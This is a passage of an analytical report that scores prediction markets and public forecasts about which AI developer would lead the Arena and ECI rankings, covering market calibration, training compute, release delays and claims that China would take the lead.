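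| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dec 2025, Google | 24 May 2025 | 7 months | Google, 47% | 47% | 0.36 | – |
| June 2026, Anthropic | late Dec 2025 | 6 months | Google, 65% | at most 35% | at least 0.845 | 2 |
| March 2026, Anthropic | late Dec 2025 | 3 months | Google, 74% | at most 26% | at least 1.10 | 2 |
| June 2026, Anthropic | late March 2026 | 3 months | Anthropic, 61% | 61% | 0.23 | 0 |
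| March 2026, Anthropic | 12 Jan 2026 | 78 days | Google, 79% | 3.6% | 1.57 | 2 |
| July 2026, Anthropic | 14 June 2026 | 47 days | Anthropic, 84% | 84% | 0.04 | 0 |
| Dec 2025, Google | soon after 18 Nov 2025 | about 6 weeks | Google, over 91% | over 91% | at most 0.02 | 0 |
| June 2026, Anthropic | 21 May 2026 | 40 days | Anthropic, 75% | 75% | 0.12 | 0 |
| March 2026, Anthropic | 1 March 2026 | 30 days | Anthropic, 54% | 54% | 0.29 | 0 |
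| Oct 2026, Google | 13 Oct 2026 | 18 days | Google, 70% | 70% | 0.14 | 2 |
| Aug 2025, Google | mid-Aug 2025 | about 2 weeks | OpenAI, 73% | at most 27% | at least 1.07 | – |
| April 2026, Anthropic | mid-April 2026 | about 2 weeks | Anthropic, 93.5% | 93.5% | at most 0.01 | 0 |
| Feb 2026, Anthropic | 27 Feb 2026 | 1 day | Anthropic, 98% | 98% | below 0.01 | 2 |

(The two rows for December 2025 use prices from year-end contracts and the result of the monthly one. The dashes mark dates before the first result on DeFi Rate's list.)

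The markets showed little sign of skill three months or more ahead. The earliest prices for the three contracts give an average score of at least 0.77, about what equal odds would get. Replacing the December price for the June contract with the late-March price would lower the average to 0.56.

Between two and seven weeks ahead, the prices' average score over seven contracts is 0.24, far better than equal odds. Their advantage over persistence comes entirely from October 2026. On the six of those contracts that allow the comparison, the prices average 0.10 and persistence averages 0.33, a skill score of about 70%. Without October, the prices average 0.09 and persistence scores a perfect 0. Persistence pointed to Anthropic for October because Anthropic had won in September, but by 13 October traders had been able to see Gemini 4 Argon's score on Arena for almost two weeks.

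If Google was already first on 13 October, as its price suggests, a person who looked up the current leader and named it with full confidence would have beaten the traders on all six contracts. These prices are therefore poor evidence that traders can foresee a change of leader weeks before it happens. The result doesn't justify forecasting with full confidence, though, because a single miss carries a penalty of 2.

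Persistence itself gets worse quickly with distance. The complete list of monthly winners is enough to score it at any range:

| Forecast made | Correct | Average Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 month ahead | 12 of 14 | 0.29 |
| 3 months ahead | 8 of 12 | 0.67 |
| 6 months ahead | 2 of 9 | 1.56 |

At three months, this is slightly better than persistence's 59% on the ECI at 90 days. At six months, it is much worse than guessing, because most of the six-month forecasts that can be checked started in a month when Google led and ended in a month when Anthropic led. The December traders made the same mistake with less confidence, which is why their poor scores of 0.845 and 1.10 may still be better than persistence's 2.

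### Were the prices miscalibrated?

A single loss by a company priced at 74% is weak evidence that the price was wrong. Google's losses in March and June both followed from the release of Claude Opus 4.6, so they shouldn't be counted as two independent failures. If the two contracts had been independent, the chance of Google losing both would have been 0.26 × 0.35, or 9%. Because they were linked, the chance could have been as high as 26%. Neither figure is low enough to be strong evidence that traders were wrong. The 3.6% chance they gave Anthropic in January is stronger evidence of a mistake, since an event with that probability should happen about once in 28 tries.

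Prices are well calibrated if events priced at 70% happen 70% of the time. In the seven contracts between two and seven weeks ahead, the favourite's average price was 77%, and the favourite won six times, or 86%. That is consistent with good calibration, but seven contracts are too few to rule out large errors in the prices. If the contracts are independent and the true rate is 77%, the standard error is 16 percentage points. Reducing it to 5 points would take about 71 contracts, or six years of monthly ones.

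Even a count of seven overstates the evidence. A version of Claude Opus 4.6 won Kalshi's contract every month from February to June 2026, so five payouts depended largely on one release. The leading company changed between consecutive monthly settlements only twice in 15 months. In effect, there have been two hard tests of the market in that time, plus the false alarm over GPT-5. Several rows in the table also come from the same contract on different dates, so the table contains less evidence than it appears to.

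Prices from the last few days would add little evidence of forecasting skill. With one day left in February, a contract on Anthropic cost 97 to 99 cents, but by then anyone could see the leader on Arena's website. An exchange that scored each contract on its final price could report an average Brier score close to zero without showing any ability to forecast.

### Money, volume and inside information

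Polymarket reported about $202 million of trading in these 15 monthly contracts, but much of it was on companies with little chance of winning. In October 2025, traders put $1.1 million into whether Microsoft would lead and $417,000 into whether Google, the eventual winner, would. In November, $2.7 million of the $7.5 million total went into the French developer Mistral, according to Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of November?*. Traders probably buy "No" on such companies at 99 cents or more to earn a small, nearly safe return. Those trades give no information about which company is in front. Kalshi's volume figures are also inflated, because they count every contract at its face value of $1. Someone who buys 1,000 contracts at 1 cent each pays $10 but adds $1,000 to the volume.

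The long-range contracts, where a good forecast would be most useful, attracted less money. When Google was priced at 79% for March 2026, the whole contract had traded about $254,000, and Anthropic's part about $22,000. According to Polyguana's *Which company has best AI model end of June?*, one company's contract for June 2026, priced near 3%, had $13,500 of orders close to the going price in mid-March. A well-informed trader could have moved prices like these with a modest sum, but would have had to lock up the money for months, which may be part of why nobody corrected Anthropic's 3.6%.

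More trading might not have made the monthly contracts more accurate. In a study published in Asterisk (2026), the founder of Google's current internal prediction market selected 6,797 Kalshi and Polymarket markets that could in principle inform someone's decisions. Among those that lasted at least 90 days, markets with more trading were more accurate. He found no statistically significant relationship between trading and accuracy among shorter ones.

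Some traders may know more than the public. Kubinec describes a group that made more than $10,000 by betting that OpenAI would release a new model by 13 December 2025, which led to suspicions that they had seen the company's plans. He doubts they had, because few people would risk a job at OpenAI for a few thousand dollars. Digital Money Box's *Betting Markets Suggest Open AI Will Release GPT-5 This Week* repeats similar speculation about new accounts that made large purchases before GPT-5 was released, but offers no evidence beyond the timing. Both cases involve bets on release dates rather than on which company would lead.

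Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* argues that insider trading is bad for other traders but should make prices more accurate. That is plausible, and if true, a good score partly reflects private knowledge, which a forecaster with only public information couldn't match. The January price suggests that little private knowledge reached the March market. Anthropic was 24 days from releasing the model that would take first place, and some of its staff presumably had a good idea of how strong it was. They may not have traded, or may not have known how Arena visitors would vote.

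The Asterisk article concludes that the contracts on AI leaders are too poor to help anyone choose a supplier or write a regulation. It objects that Kalshi's weekly contracts cover too short a time and that AI experts don't find Arena's votes credible. Both objections are to the design of the contracts, and an exchange could meet them by listing longer contracts on a better measure. The record on Arena suggests that longer contracts alone wouldn't be enough. A customer who signs a one-year deal needs to know who will lead in six or twelve months, and of the two prices above from at least six months ahead, the real-money one had the wrong company in front.

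## Did money, computing power or talent show which company would lead?

Many people who publicly named a future leader gave a reason, usually a head start, more chips, more money or better researchers. A good reason could be more useful than a market price, because outsiders often learn of a company's chip orders and senior hires months before its next model appears.

### OpenAI's head start

In June 2023 Rajan Anandan, an investor and former head of Google in India, asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, whether an Indian start-up could build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT. DailyAI quoted Altman as answering, "It's totally hopeless to compete with us on training foundation models." He added that people should try anyway.

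This sounds like a claim that nobody could catch OpenAI, but Anandan's question was narrower. According to Analytics Drift, he wanted to know what three very good engineers could build with $10 million each. In February 2025 Altman told an audience in India that the remark may have been taken out of context. It was about cost at a particular time, he said, and he still thought it expensive to stay at the frontier of pre-trained models, as Storyboard18 reported. (Pre-training is the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text.)

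If we still read the remark as a forecast about all rivals, it failed in under nine months, when Claude 3 Opus took first place on the ECI. A weaker forecast, that OpenAI would usually lead because of its head start, would have done well on the ECI, where OpenAI has led on 73% of days since then. It would have done badly on Arena, where OpenAI won none of Polymarket's 15 monthly contracts.

In May 2026, an article in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) about Anthropic's rising valuation and Claude's popularity described OpenAI as playing catch-up despite its early lead. OpenAI was first on the ECI the day the article came out.

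### Google, written off twice

In early April 2023, Luke Sernau, a senior Google engineer, argued in an internal memo that neither Google nor OpenAI was in a position to win because free open models would overtake both. The research firm SemiAnalysis published the leaked memo in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* (Patel and Ahmad, 2023), but disagreed with its argument. Fortune (2023) identified Sernau as the memo's author.

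Sernau pointed out that hobbyists were adapting Meta's LLaMA model at home for about $100 within weeks of its leak that March. They used low-rank adaptation, which leaves the model's original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of corrections to them. Corrections from different people can be combined, so improvements accumulate, whereas training a giant model from scratch discards earlier improvements. Sernau concluded that small models would overtake large ones because people could improve them faster. He also thought secrecy was pointless because Google's researchers kept leaving for rivals and taking their knowledge with them.

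Some of Sernau's evidence came from a test in which users preferred a small open model called Koala to ChatGPT, or had no preference, more than half the time. But people who judge answers to ordinary prompts can easily miss a large difference in ability. The largest version of Llama 2, released that July, scored 113 on the ECI, about 13 points below GPT-4. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B beat GPT-4's score in July 2024, but by then GPT-4 was 16 months old and no longer led. No open-weight model has ever led the ECI. OpenAI did lose its edge, as Sernau expected, but to Anthropic and Google, which keep their best models' parameters secret.

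SemiAnalysis made the opposite case for Google in August 2023. Patel and Nishball (2023), in *Google Gemini Eats The World*, forecast that Google would use five times GPT-4's pre-training compute by the end of that year, and said that 20 times was within reach by the end of 2024. Business Insider's *AI bros are at war over declarations that Google's upcoming Gemini AI* (2023) summarised this as a claim that Google would win because it had the most top chips, but Patel and Nishball doubted that Google would dare to release its models without weakening them. The compute forecast is hard to check because Epoch AI lists no training compute for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 2.5 Pro or 3 Pro. As a forecast of who would lead, it was much too early, since Google first led the ECI 19 months later, for 16 days.

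Three years after that article, SemiAnalysis published *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking* (Kan, Brookhart and colleagues, 7 August 2026), which put Google's odds of having a state-of-the-art model again at zero. Dylan Patel co-wrote both articles.

The case rested mainly on talent. Two days earlier, Google had announced that Demis Hassabis would no longer run Google DeepMind from day to day and that Jeff Dean, its former chief scientist, was leaving with three other senior researchers. Kan and colleagues also pointed out that Google was selling chips its own researchers could have used. More than 20% of the AI chips Google was due to ship between mid-2026 and the end of 2027 were going directly to Anthropic. They rejected the objection that new leaders might do better, because they blamed a slow and timid company culture more than any individual.

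ETtoday's *Gemini 3.5 Pro為何遲遲未登場？* (2026) reports that current and former DeepMind staff told the news site Axios that low morale had helped delay Google's next large model. Google denied this and said that fewer of its AI staff had left in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier.

Arena added Gemini 4 Argon to its text board 54 days after the SemiAnalysis article, and Google was in first place there at the end of October, so the forecast of zero failed on that board in under three months. It may still hold on benchmark indices, where Google's return is less clear. Kan and colleagues also expected Meta and xAI to pass Google by the end of 2026. That could still happen, but Google held the top three places on Arena in late November.

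Talent may still matter despite this failure. Google was already promoting Gemini 4, so the researchers who left had probably done much of the work on it, and their absence may hurt only later models. Departures are a poor guide to the next few months, and it's too early to tell whether they are a better guide over a longer period.

Some of the evidence was also weak. Kan and colleagues repeated industry talk that the unreleased Gemini 3.5 Pro was about as good as Claude Opus 4.5. But Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, on sale since February, already scores 155 on the ECI, compared with about 150 for Claude Opus 4.5, so the talk was either wrong or about one skill, such as coding.

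### Meta's and xAI's forecasts about themselves

In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, forecast in an open letter that Llama models would become the most advanced in the industry from 2025. The forecast was reasonable at the time. Llama 3.1-405B, released that month, was only one point behind the leader, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on the ECI. In November Fortune (2024) judged that Llama had mostly caught up with closed models in speed and accuracy. Meta also had many chips. Patel and Nishball had expected it to own the second-largest stock of Nvidia's H100, then the leading AI chip.

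Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta released in April 2025, scored 133 on the ECI, 12 points behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. Epoch AI estimates that Meta trained Maverick with about a seventeenth of the compute it had used for Llama 3.1-405B. A forecaster would have learned little about Maverick from counting Meta's chips, because Meta used so few of them to train it.

Meta then built a research group, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and a model family, Muse. Muse Spark, from April 2026, scored 154.6, about three points behind OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro. Meta had closed most of the score gap in a year with a model that was neither open-weight nor part of the Llama family, though no Meta model has led the ECI. Meta returned to open weights in August with Muse Glimmer, and Zuckerberg argued that American open models should be the best in the world, as Fortune (2026) reported.

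Elon Musk made a bolder forecast for xAI. On 22 July 2024 he announced that xAI had started training on a Memphis cluster of 100,000 H100 chips, later named Colossus. He said it would produce the "world's most powerful AI by every metric by December of this year", according to Digital Trends' *Musk promises to deliver ‘the world’s most powerful AI’ by later this year*. By September, Fortune (2024) was calling the planned model, Grok 3, potentially the next leader. VentureBeat's reporter doubted the date because Musk had missed so many others.

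xAI had not released Grok 3 by the end of December. On 13 February 2025, Musk told a summit in Dubai that it was "scary smart" (R&D World also reports his claims that it beat ChatGPT and Gemini), and xAI released it four days later. It scored 139.1 on the ECI, almost four points below OpenAI's o1, which was already two months old. That score may slightly understate Grok 3's ability, because the smaller Grok-3 mini scored 141.1 with its reasoning set to high, and the full model might also have gained from more reasoning. But o1 also scored higher than Grok-3 mini, so xAI did not lead on "every metric".

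Still, the chips did make xAI a contender. Grok 4 came within a point of the ECI record in July 2025, and Grok 4.1 led Arena for a day that November.

A company's chips can also end up helping its rivals. Musk said in 2024 that the Memphis cluster would give xAI a significant advantage, but less than two years later Anthropic was renting part of it. In May, Fortune (2026) described a reported deal in which Anthropic would pay xAI $1.25 billion a month for computing power until May 2029. Anthropic announced, in a statement carried by GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, that it had secured capacity in Colossus 1 and 2 from SpaceX, which had merged with xAI.

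### Anthropic's pitch deck

In April 2023 the news site TechCrunch obtained a presentation Anthropic had prepared for investors. AIwire's *AI Startup Anthropic Pursues $5B Investment for OpenAI Showdown* (2023) quotes the presentation's prediction that the companies with the best 2025/26 models would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Anthropic wanted to raise $5 billion over two years and planned to spend $1 billion within 18 months on Claude-Next, a model meant to be ten times more powerful than existing AI.

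Anthropic took only 11 months to reach first place on the ECI, with Claude 3 Opus. In the deck, Anthropic estimated that training Claude-Next would take about 10²⁵ operations. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had already used twice that many to train GPT-4.

The sentence about 2025/26 is harder to score. It doesn't name a company, and the later "cycles" have hardly begun. If it means that one company would pull away, there was no sign of that by September 2026, since the lead on the ECI had changed hands six times since the start of 2025. If it means that a small group would leave everyone else behind, Meta's recovery from 12 points behind to three is evidence against it so far. (Whether an early lead can feed on itself is a separate question, which "Could one developer pull away from the rest?" takes up.)

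Spending would have been a mixed guide to Anthropic's rise. Fortune reported that OpenAI had signed infrastructure deals worth more than $1 trillion, while Anthropic was on course to spend $2.8 billion more cash in 2025 than it took in. A forecaster who picked the bigger spender would have been right on the ECI until June 2026, but wrong on Arena every month from February to September.

Valuations are a worse guide, because investors partly react to past success. Anthropic's valuation passed OpenAI's in May 2026, when it reached $965 billion against OpenAI's $852 billion. By then Anthropic had led Arena for almost four months.

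### How many points is more compute worth?

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Companies rarely publish it, so Epoch AI estimates it and labels each estimate with a confidence level. The table lists seven models from 2025, with their ECI scores from Epoch AI's July 2026 data.

| Model | Company | Released (2025) | Training compute (10²⁴ operations) | Confidence | ECI |
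| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July | 500 | speculative | 147.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | February | 380 | likely | 137.6 |
| Grok 3 | xAI | February | 350 | likely | 139.1 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August | 66 | speculative | 150.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | February | 33 | likely | 141.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January | 3.5 | confident | 139.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | April | 2.2 | likely | 133.0 |

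None of the three largest training runs produced the highest score. GPT-5 beat Grok 4 by 2.9 points with less than a seventh of the compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat GPT-4.5, which was released three days later, with less than a tenth of the compute. DeepSeek-R1 scored about the same as Grok 3 with a hundredth of the compute.

We can't conclude from this that compute does nothing, because the companies also used different data and methods. A fairer test compares models that one company made at the same time in much the same way. Meta released three sizes of Llama 3.1 on a single day:

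| Model | Training compute (10²⁴ operations) | ECI (90% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 1.2 | 115.1 (105.5–121.3) |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 7.9 | 125.4 (122.7–129.6) |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 38 | 129.0 (126.6–132.9) |

More compute clearly helped here. The largest model had 32 times the compute of the smallest and scored 13.9 points more, or about 9 points for each tenfold increase. The gain was smaller between the two larger models, at about 5 points per tenfold increase.

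To compare two companies, we can split the score gap between their models A and B into a part due to compute and a part due to everything else:

$$C_A - C_B = k\,\log_{10}\frac{F_A}{F_B} + (u_A - u_B)$$

Here *C* is the ECI score, *F* is training compute, *k* is the number of points gained per tenfold increase in compute, and *u* is the contribution of a company's data and methods. Grok 4 used 7.6 times as much compute as GPT-5, and log₁₀ 7.6 is 0.88. If *k* is 9, compute alone would put Grok 4 about 8 points ahead. It scored 2.9 points lower than GPT-5, so OpenAI's data and methods added about 11 points more than xAI's. If *k* is 5, they added about 7 points more.

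These numbers are rough. The value of *k* comes from three models of one family in 2024, and Epoch AI's compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are speculative. But compute could explain the order of the two models only if OpenAI used more of it than xAI did, which would mean the estimated ratio is wrong by more than a factor of 7.6.

One likely reason for these large differences is the move to reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI's o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 are reasoning models, but GPT-4.5 isn't. A forecaster in 2024 who extended the old relationship between pre-training compute and capability would have expected GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 to be well ahead.

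### Getting into the leading group

The same arithmetic suggests that compute should be better at predicting which companies can compete for the lead than which one will hold it. With *k* = 9, a start-up with a thousandth of the leader's compute and equally good methods would be 27 points behind, or about two years of progress at the ECI's recent pace. Among companies whose compute is within a factor of ten of each other, the effect is at most 9 points, and the comparison of GPT-5 with Grok 4 suggests that differences in data and methods can have just as large an effect.

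A SemiAnalysis article from August 2023 allows a small test of whether computing power showed who would lead. Patel and Nishball named six organisations whose researchers would have the most compute: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Musk's X and Meta. They considered Hugging Face, Databricks and Together, among others, too "GPU-poor" to compete, and they expected Europe to fall behind.

Three of the six have produced every model that has set an ECI record since then, and Musk's xAI has led Arena. None of the companies they called GPU-poor has led on either measure. But Google, which they considered the richest in compute, led the ECI for only 39 days in the following three years. Their article identified the contenders well but was a poor guide to which of them would lead.

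The list was also fairly easy to write, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were already famous for their models in 2023. Someone who knew nothing about their chips might have named them too. Inflection never led on either measure, and no Chinese company was named on the list, although Patel and Nishball expected several Chinese companies to own more than 100,000 advanced chips by the end of 2024. DeepSeek-R1's score shows the risk of relying too strictly on compute, even for this purpose.

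### Delays, a suspension and training pauses

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in May 2026 that Gemini 3.5 Pro would come out in June, but it didn't. Business Today's *Google’s Gemini 3.5 Pro delayed; Performance falls short of expectations* cites a Bloomberg report that the model was weak at coding. Google added more programming examples to its training data in late June, found the improvement too small, and restarted training. In August, IT之家's *消息称谷歌已搁置发布Gemini 3.5 Pro AI模型* (2026) repeated SemiAnalysis' claim that Google had probably shelved the model. At the time, Google ranked eighth among developers on Artificial Analysis' index, though Pichai had just told investors he was confident that Gemini would keep a leading position.

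Outsiders could hardly have known in May that this particular model would fail at coding. They could have allowed for a delay. Musk and Pichai both promised a model by a given month, and both missed it. A forecast that depends on a release should include the chance that the release doesn't happen:

$$P(\text{lead}) = P(\text{release})\,P(\text{lead} \mid \text{release}) + P(\text{no release})\,P(\text{lead} \mid \text{no release})$$

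Suppose a forecaster in May gave Google a 60% chance of leading at the end of June if Gemini 3.5 Pro was out by then, and 5% if it wasn't. A forecaster who took Pichai at his word would put Google's overall chance at 60%, while one who gave the release even odds would put it at 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.05, or about 33%.

Anthropic led Arena all summer, so shelving the model didn't change the leader there. It may have prevented a change, but nobody outside Google can say how the finished model would have ranked.

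The suspension of Claude Fable 5 from 12 June to 1 July threatened Anthropic's lead more directly. The ECI still counted the model, but if it had counted only models on sale, OpenAI would have led for those 19 days, because GPT-5.5 Pro was three points ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, the best model Anthropic could still offer. Claude Fable 5 returned with new safety classifiers, programs that screen requests, which Anthropic acknowledged would also flag some harmless coding work. The model was still first on LiveBench's coding average in late August, with 85.99 to 83.94 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to 商傳媒.

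In March, Fortune (2026) reported on a leaked draft announcement in which Anthropic described an unreleased model as far ahead of all others in cyber capabilities and planned to give a small group of users access first. A forecaster could have concluded from this that Anthropic might limit access to its strongest models. A government order three days after a public release was much harder to foresee, and its timing was almost unpredictable.

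OpenAI paused training of its most capable models more than once in 2026 and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported in September that the decision followed internal safety tests. Unlike a suspension, a training pause lets models already on sale keep their scores, so GPT-6 Astra could stay first on the ECI until a rival passed it. But the median record has lasted about seven weeks, so even a two-month delay gives rivals a good chance to overtake it.

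In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote an essay calling for a slower pace of improvement, which Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed, but no industry-wide halt followed. International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* lists new products from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on 7 and 8 October, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The news about GPT-6.1 was a good reason to lower OpenAI's chance of setting a record in October, but a much weaker one to lower its chance for the end of the year.

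## How have predictions that China would take the lead fared?

People have predicted since at least 2017 that China would take the lead. The delays and suspensions of 2026 did not move a Chinese company into first place on the ECI or on Arena's text board.

### From China's 2017 plan to the American warnings

In July 2017 China's State Council published its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*, which set targets for China to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, lead the world in some AI technologies and applications by 2025, and be the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. That November Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, told an American audience that the plan was for China to catch up by 2020, be better by 2025 and dominate the industry by 2030.

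Schmidt's version of the 2025 target is bolder than the plan's and much easier to check. It was wrong as measured by the ECI. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, one of the strongest Chinese models of 2025, scored 145.3 in Epoch AI's early edition of the index, almost nine points behind Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The plan's target is easy to meet because it refers only to "some" technologies, which could be almost anything. China already leads in industrial robots, for example.

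Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who once ran Google's business in China, gave the fullest argument for China in his book *AI Superpowers* (2018). He thought the big discoveries in deep learning, the method behind today's AI, had mostly been made, so countries would now compete at applying them. That takes plenty of data, determined entrepreneurs, competent engineers and a helpful government. In his view, China had all four, and its people produced unusually rich data because they paid for so much by phone. Lee expected China to gain ground within five years in every field he considered, but he expected the United States to remain ahead in business software. He acknowledged that another breakthrough as large as deep learning could upset his forecast.

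Large language models were arguably that breakthrough. They learn mostly from text that companies in any country can collect, so China's payment data helped little. Computing power also mattered more than Lee had expected.

In August 2020, Schmidt and the political scientist Graham Allison wrote in *Is China Beating the U.S. to AI Supremacy?* that China was on course to overtake the United States within a decade. They cited China's size, data collection and national determination. The US National Security Commission on AI, which Schmidt chaired, warned in March 2021 that China could become the world leader within ten years "if current trends do not change".

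The trends did change. In October 2022 the US government restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Both warnings were meant to prompt this kind of response, so an American lead in 2026 doesn't show that Schmidt and his colleagues misjudged the trends of 2020. The ten-year period in their forecast also hasn't ended.

Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding disagreed with these predictions in *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* (Foreign Affairs, June 2023). They argued that Chinese developers of language models depended on American research and chips, so the United States could regulate AI without losing its lead to China. So far they have been right that the United States would stay ahead.

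### DeepSeek-R1 and the 40% price

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model. OpenAI's o1, then first on the ECI, was only 34 days old. R1 narrowly beat o1 on several well-known tests, as State of AI Report's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* recounts:

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-R1 | o1 | Difference in problems solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 79.8% | 79.2% | less than 1 of 30 |
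| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 97.3% | 96.4% | 4 or 5 of 500 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 49.2% | 48.9% | 1 or 2 of 500 |

DeepSeek trained R1 to reason with a method called GRPO. The model generates several answers to one problem, a fixed rule scores them, and training makes the better answers more likely. This makes training simpler because it requires neither labelled examples of reasoning nor a second "critic" model to evaluate the answers.

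R1 cost far less to train than its American rivals, which surprised people more than its scores did. Investors began to doubt that the biggest spender would win. Large American technology companies temporarily lost more than $1 trillion in market value, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. On prediction markets, the odds of a Chinese model taking first place passed 40%, up from the figure of around 2% that Kubinec reported for late December.

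That fall looks like a complete change of mind, but it may not have been one. Kubinec doesn't give the contract's deadline. Suppose it was the end of 2025. A 40% chance spread evenly over 11 months is a chance *h* each month, where

$$(1-h)^{11} = 0.6, \qquad h \approx 4.5\%$$

With a week left, the probability would be only about 1%, so a trader who never revised their estimate of the monthly chance would have ended the year close to the actual price. If the contract had a later deadline, however, the fall to 2% does show that traders had become less confident.

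No Chinese model took first place on Arena in 2025, so the 40% forecast would score 0.32 on a contract that expired that year, better than the 0.5 for even odds but worse than the zero for persistence. One event can't show that 40% was too high, but public information in January should have held the price down. OpenAI had announced o3 on 20 December 2024, a month before R1 came out, so traders who compared R1 with o1 were using a model that OpenAI had already said it could beat. When OpenAI released o3 in April, it scored 147.1 on the ECI, about seven points above R1.

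The State of AI Report's essay similarly infers too much from thin margins when it calls a Chinese overtake "a matter of release timing." Matching the best model on sale shows that a developer can catch up with what its rivals have already released, but to take the lead it must also beat what they are about to release.

In early November 2025 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, told the Financial Times that China was "going to win the AI race", citing cheaper energy and lighter regulation. Within hours Nvidia published a softer statement in which he said China was "nanoseconds behind" America and that it was vital for America to win by attracting developers worldwide. Nvidia wanted permission to sell more chips in China, so Huang had a commercial reason to argue that restrictions on those sales weren't working.

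His case is stronger if "winning" means attracting developers rather than leading the capability rankings. OpenRouter gives programmers access to many companies' models through one connection. In the week to 22 November 2026, Chinese models processed more text there than all others combined for the 30th week in a row, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). Low prices are a large part of the reason. OpenRouter's figures exclude people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly, so China's share of all use is surely smaller.

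### Did the two countries trade places?

According to Epoch AI, every model to set an ECI record since 2023 came from the United States. Stanford HAI seems to contradict this, stating in its report's chapter highlights that American and Chinese models have "traded places" at the top of performance rankings several times since early 2025. Journalists repeated the claim, for example in The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026).

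The body of the Stanford report differs from its highlights. It uses Arena's text ratings with style control on, from a copy of the leaderboard made in March 2026. The only episode it names is February 2025, when o1 had 1,405 points and DeepSeek-R1 had 1,400. The report variously says that R1 "trailed" the top American model, that it "briefly matched" it, and that DeepSeek "matched and surpassed" the top American systems. Only "trailed" fits these ratings. The report's web page, Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), describes the chart of these ratings as showing American models in the lead throughout.

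Five points is a small difference, so "matched" is defensible. But the data don't support "traded places", because Epoch AI and Stanford HAI measure different things and the United States has always been first in both.

They do disagree about how close China has come. The table adds data from IT之家's weekly reports on Arena to Stanford's data for two dates. The last column is calculated with the Bradley-Terry formula.

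| Date | Best American model | Best Chinese model | Score gap | Chance that a visitor prefers the American model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 2025 | o1, 1,405 | DeepSeek-R1, 1,400 | 5 | 51% |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, 1,503 | Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, 1,464 | 39 | 56% |
| 27 July to 2 August 2026 | Claude Fable 5, 1,509 | Qwen3.8-Max, 1,496 | 13 | 52% |
| 23 to 29 November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon, 1,527 | Kimi K3, 1,488 | 39 | 56% |

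Stanford HAI expresses the March gap as 2.7% and concludes that it has "effectively closed". That percentage is meaningless because Arena's scale has no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would shrink the gap to 1.6% without changing visitors' preferences or the ranking. The 56% figure is a fairer description, though the advantage may be larger on hard problems.

The ECI shows those differences more clearly. In Epoch AI's early edition of the index, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145.1 with a narrow interval. The normal-distribution calculation used earlier for changes of leader gives a probability above 99% that Gemini 3 Pro was more capable than Kimi K2 Thinking. Although measurement error can put the wrong company first, only an implausibly large error would have put the wrong country first.

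### Kimi K3 and a prediction graded as a hit

In October 2025 the State of AI Report, an annual review led by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicted that within a year a Chinese lab would overtake the "US lab dominated frontier" on a major leaderboard such as LMArena or Artificial Analysis. Air Street Press' *The State of AI 2025* (2025) shortened the prediction to a Chinese lab topping a global leaderboard.

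Moonshot AI came closest to putting China in the lead with Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, which it announced on 16 July 2026. By Moonshot's own count, Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 benchmarks, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) pointed out that 24 of the 35 benchmarks tested vision or work as an agent, and none tested long documents or cyber security. Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3 third, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

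Kimi K3 took first place on one Arena board, where visitors ask for web pages and vote on the results. IT之家 reported it at the top in the week of 13 to 19 July. By the week ending 2 August, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was 29 points ahead, so the Chinese lead lasted 17 days at most. Kimi K3 was 13th on the main text board at that time.

State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) graded the prediction a "Hit" because of this result, while noting that it was "not overall or sustained model supremacy". Before the grading, the essay on the same prediction had set a stricter test, which required broad capability and a lead that survives routine updates and ruled out "a narrow subtask win". The prediction failed that test because a leaderboard for web pages covers only a narrow subtask.

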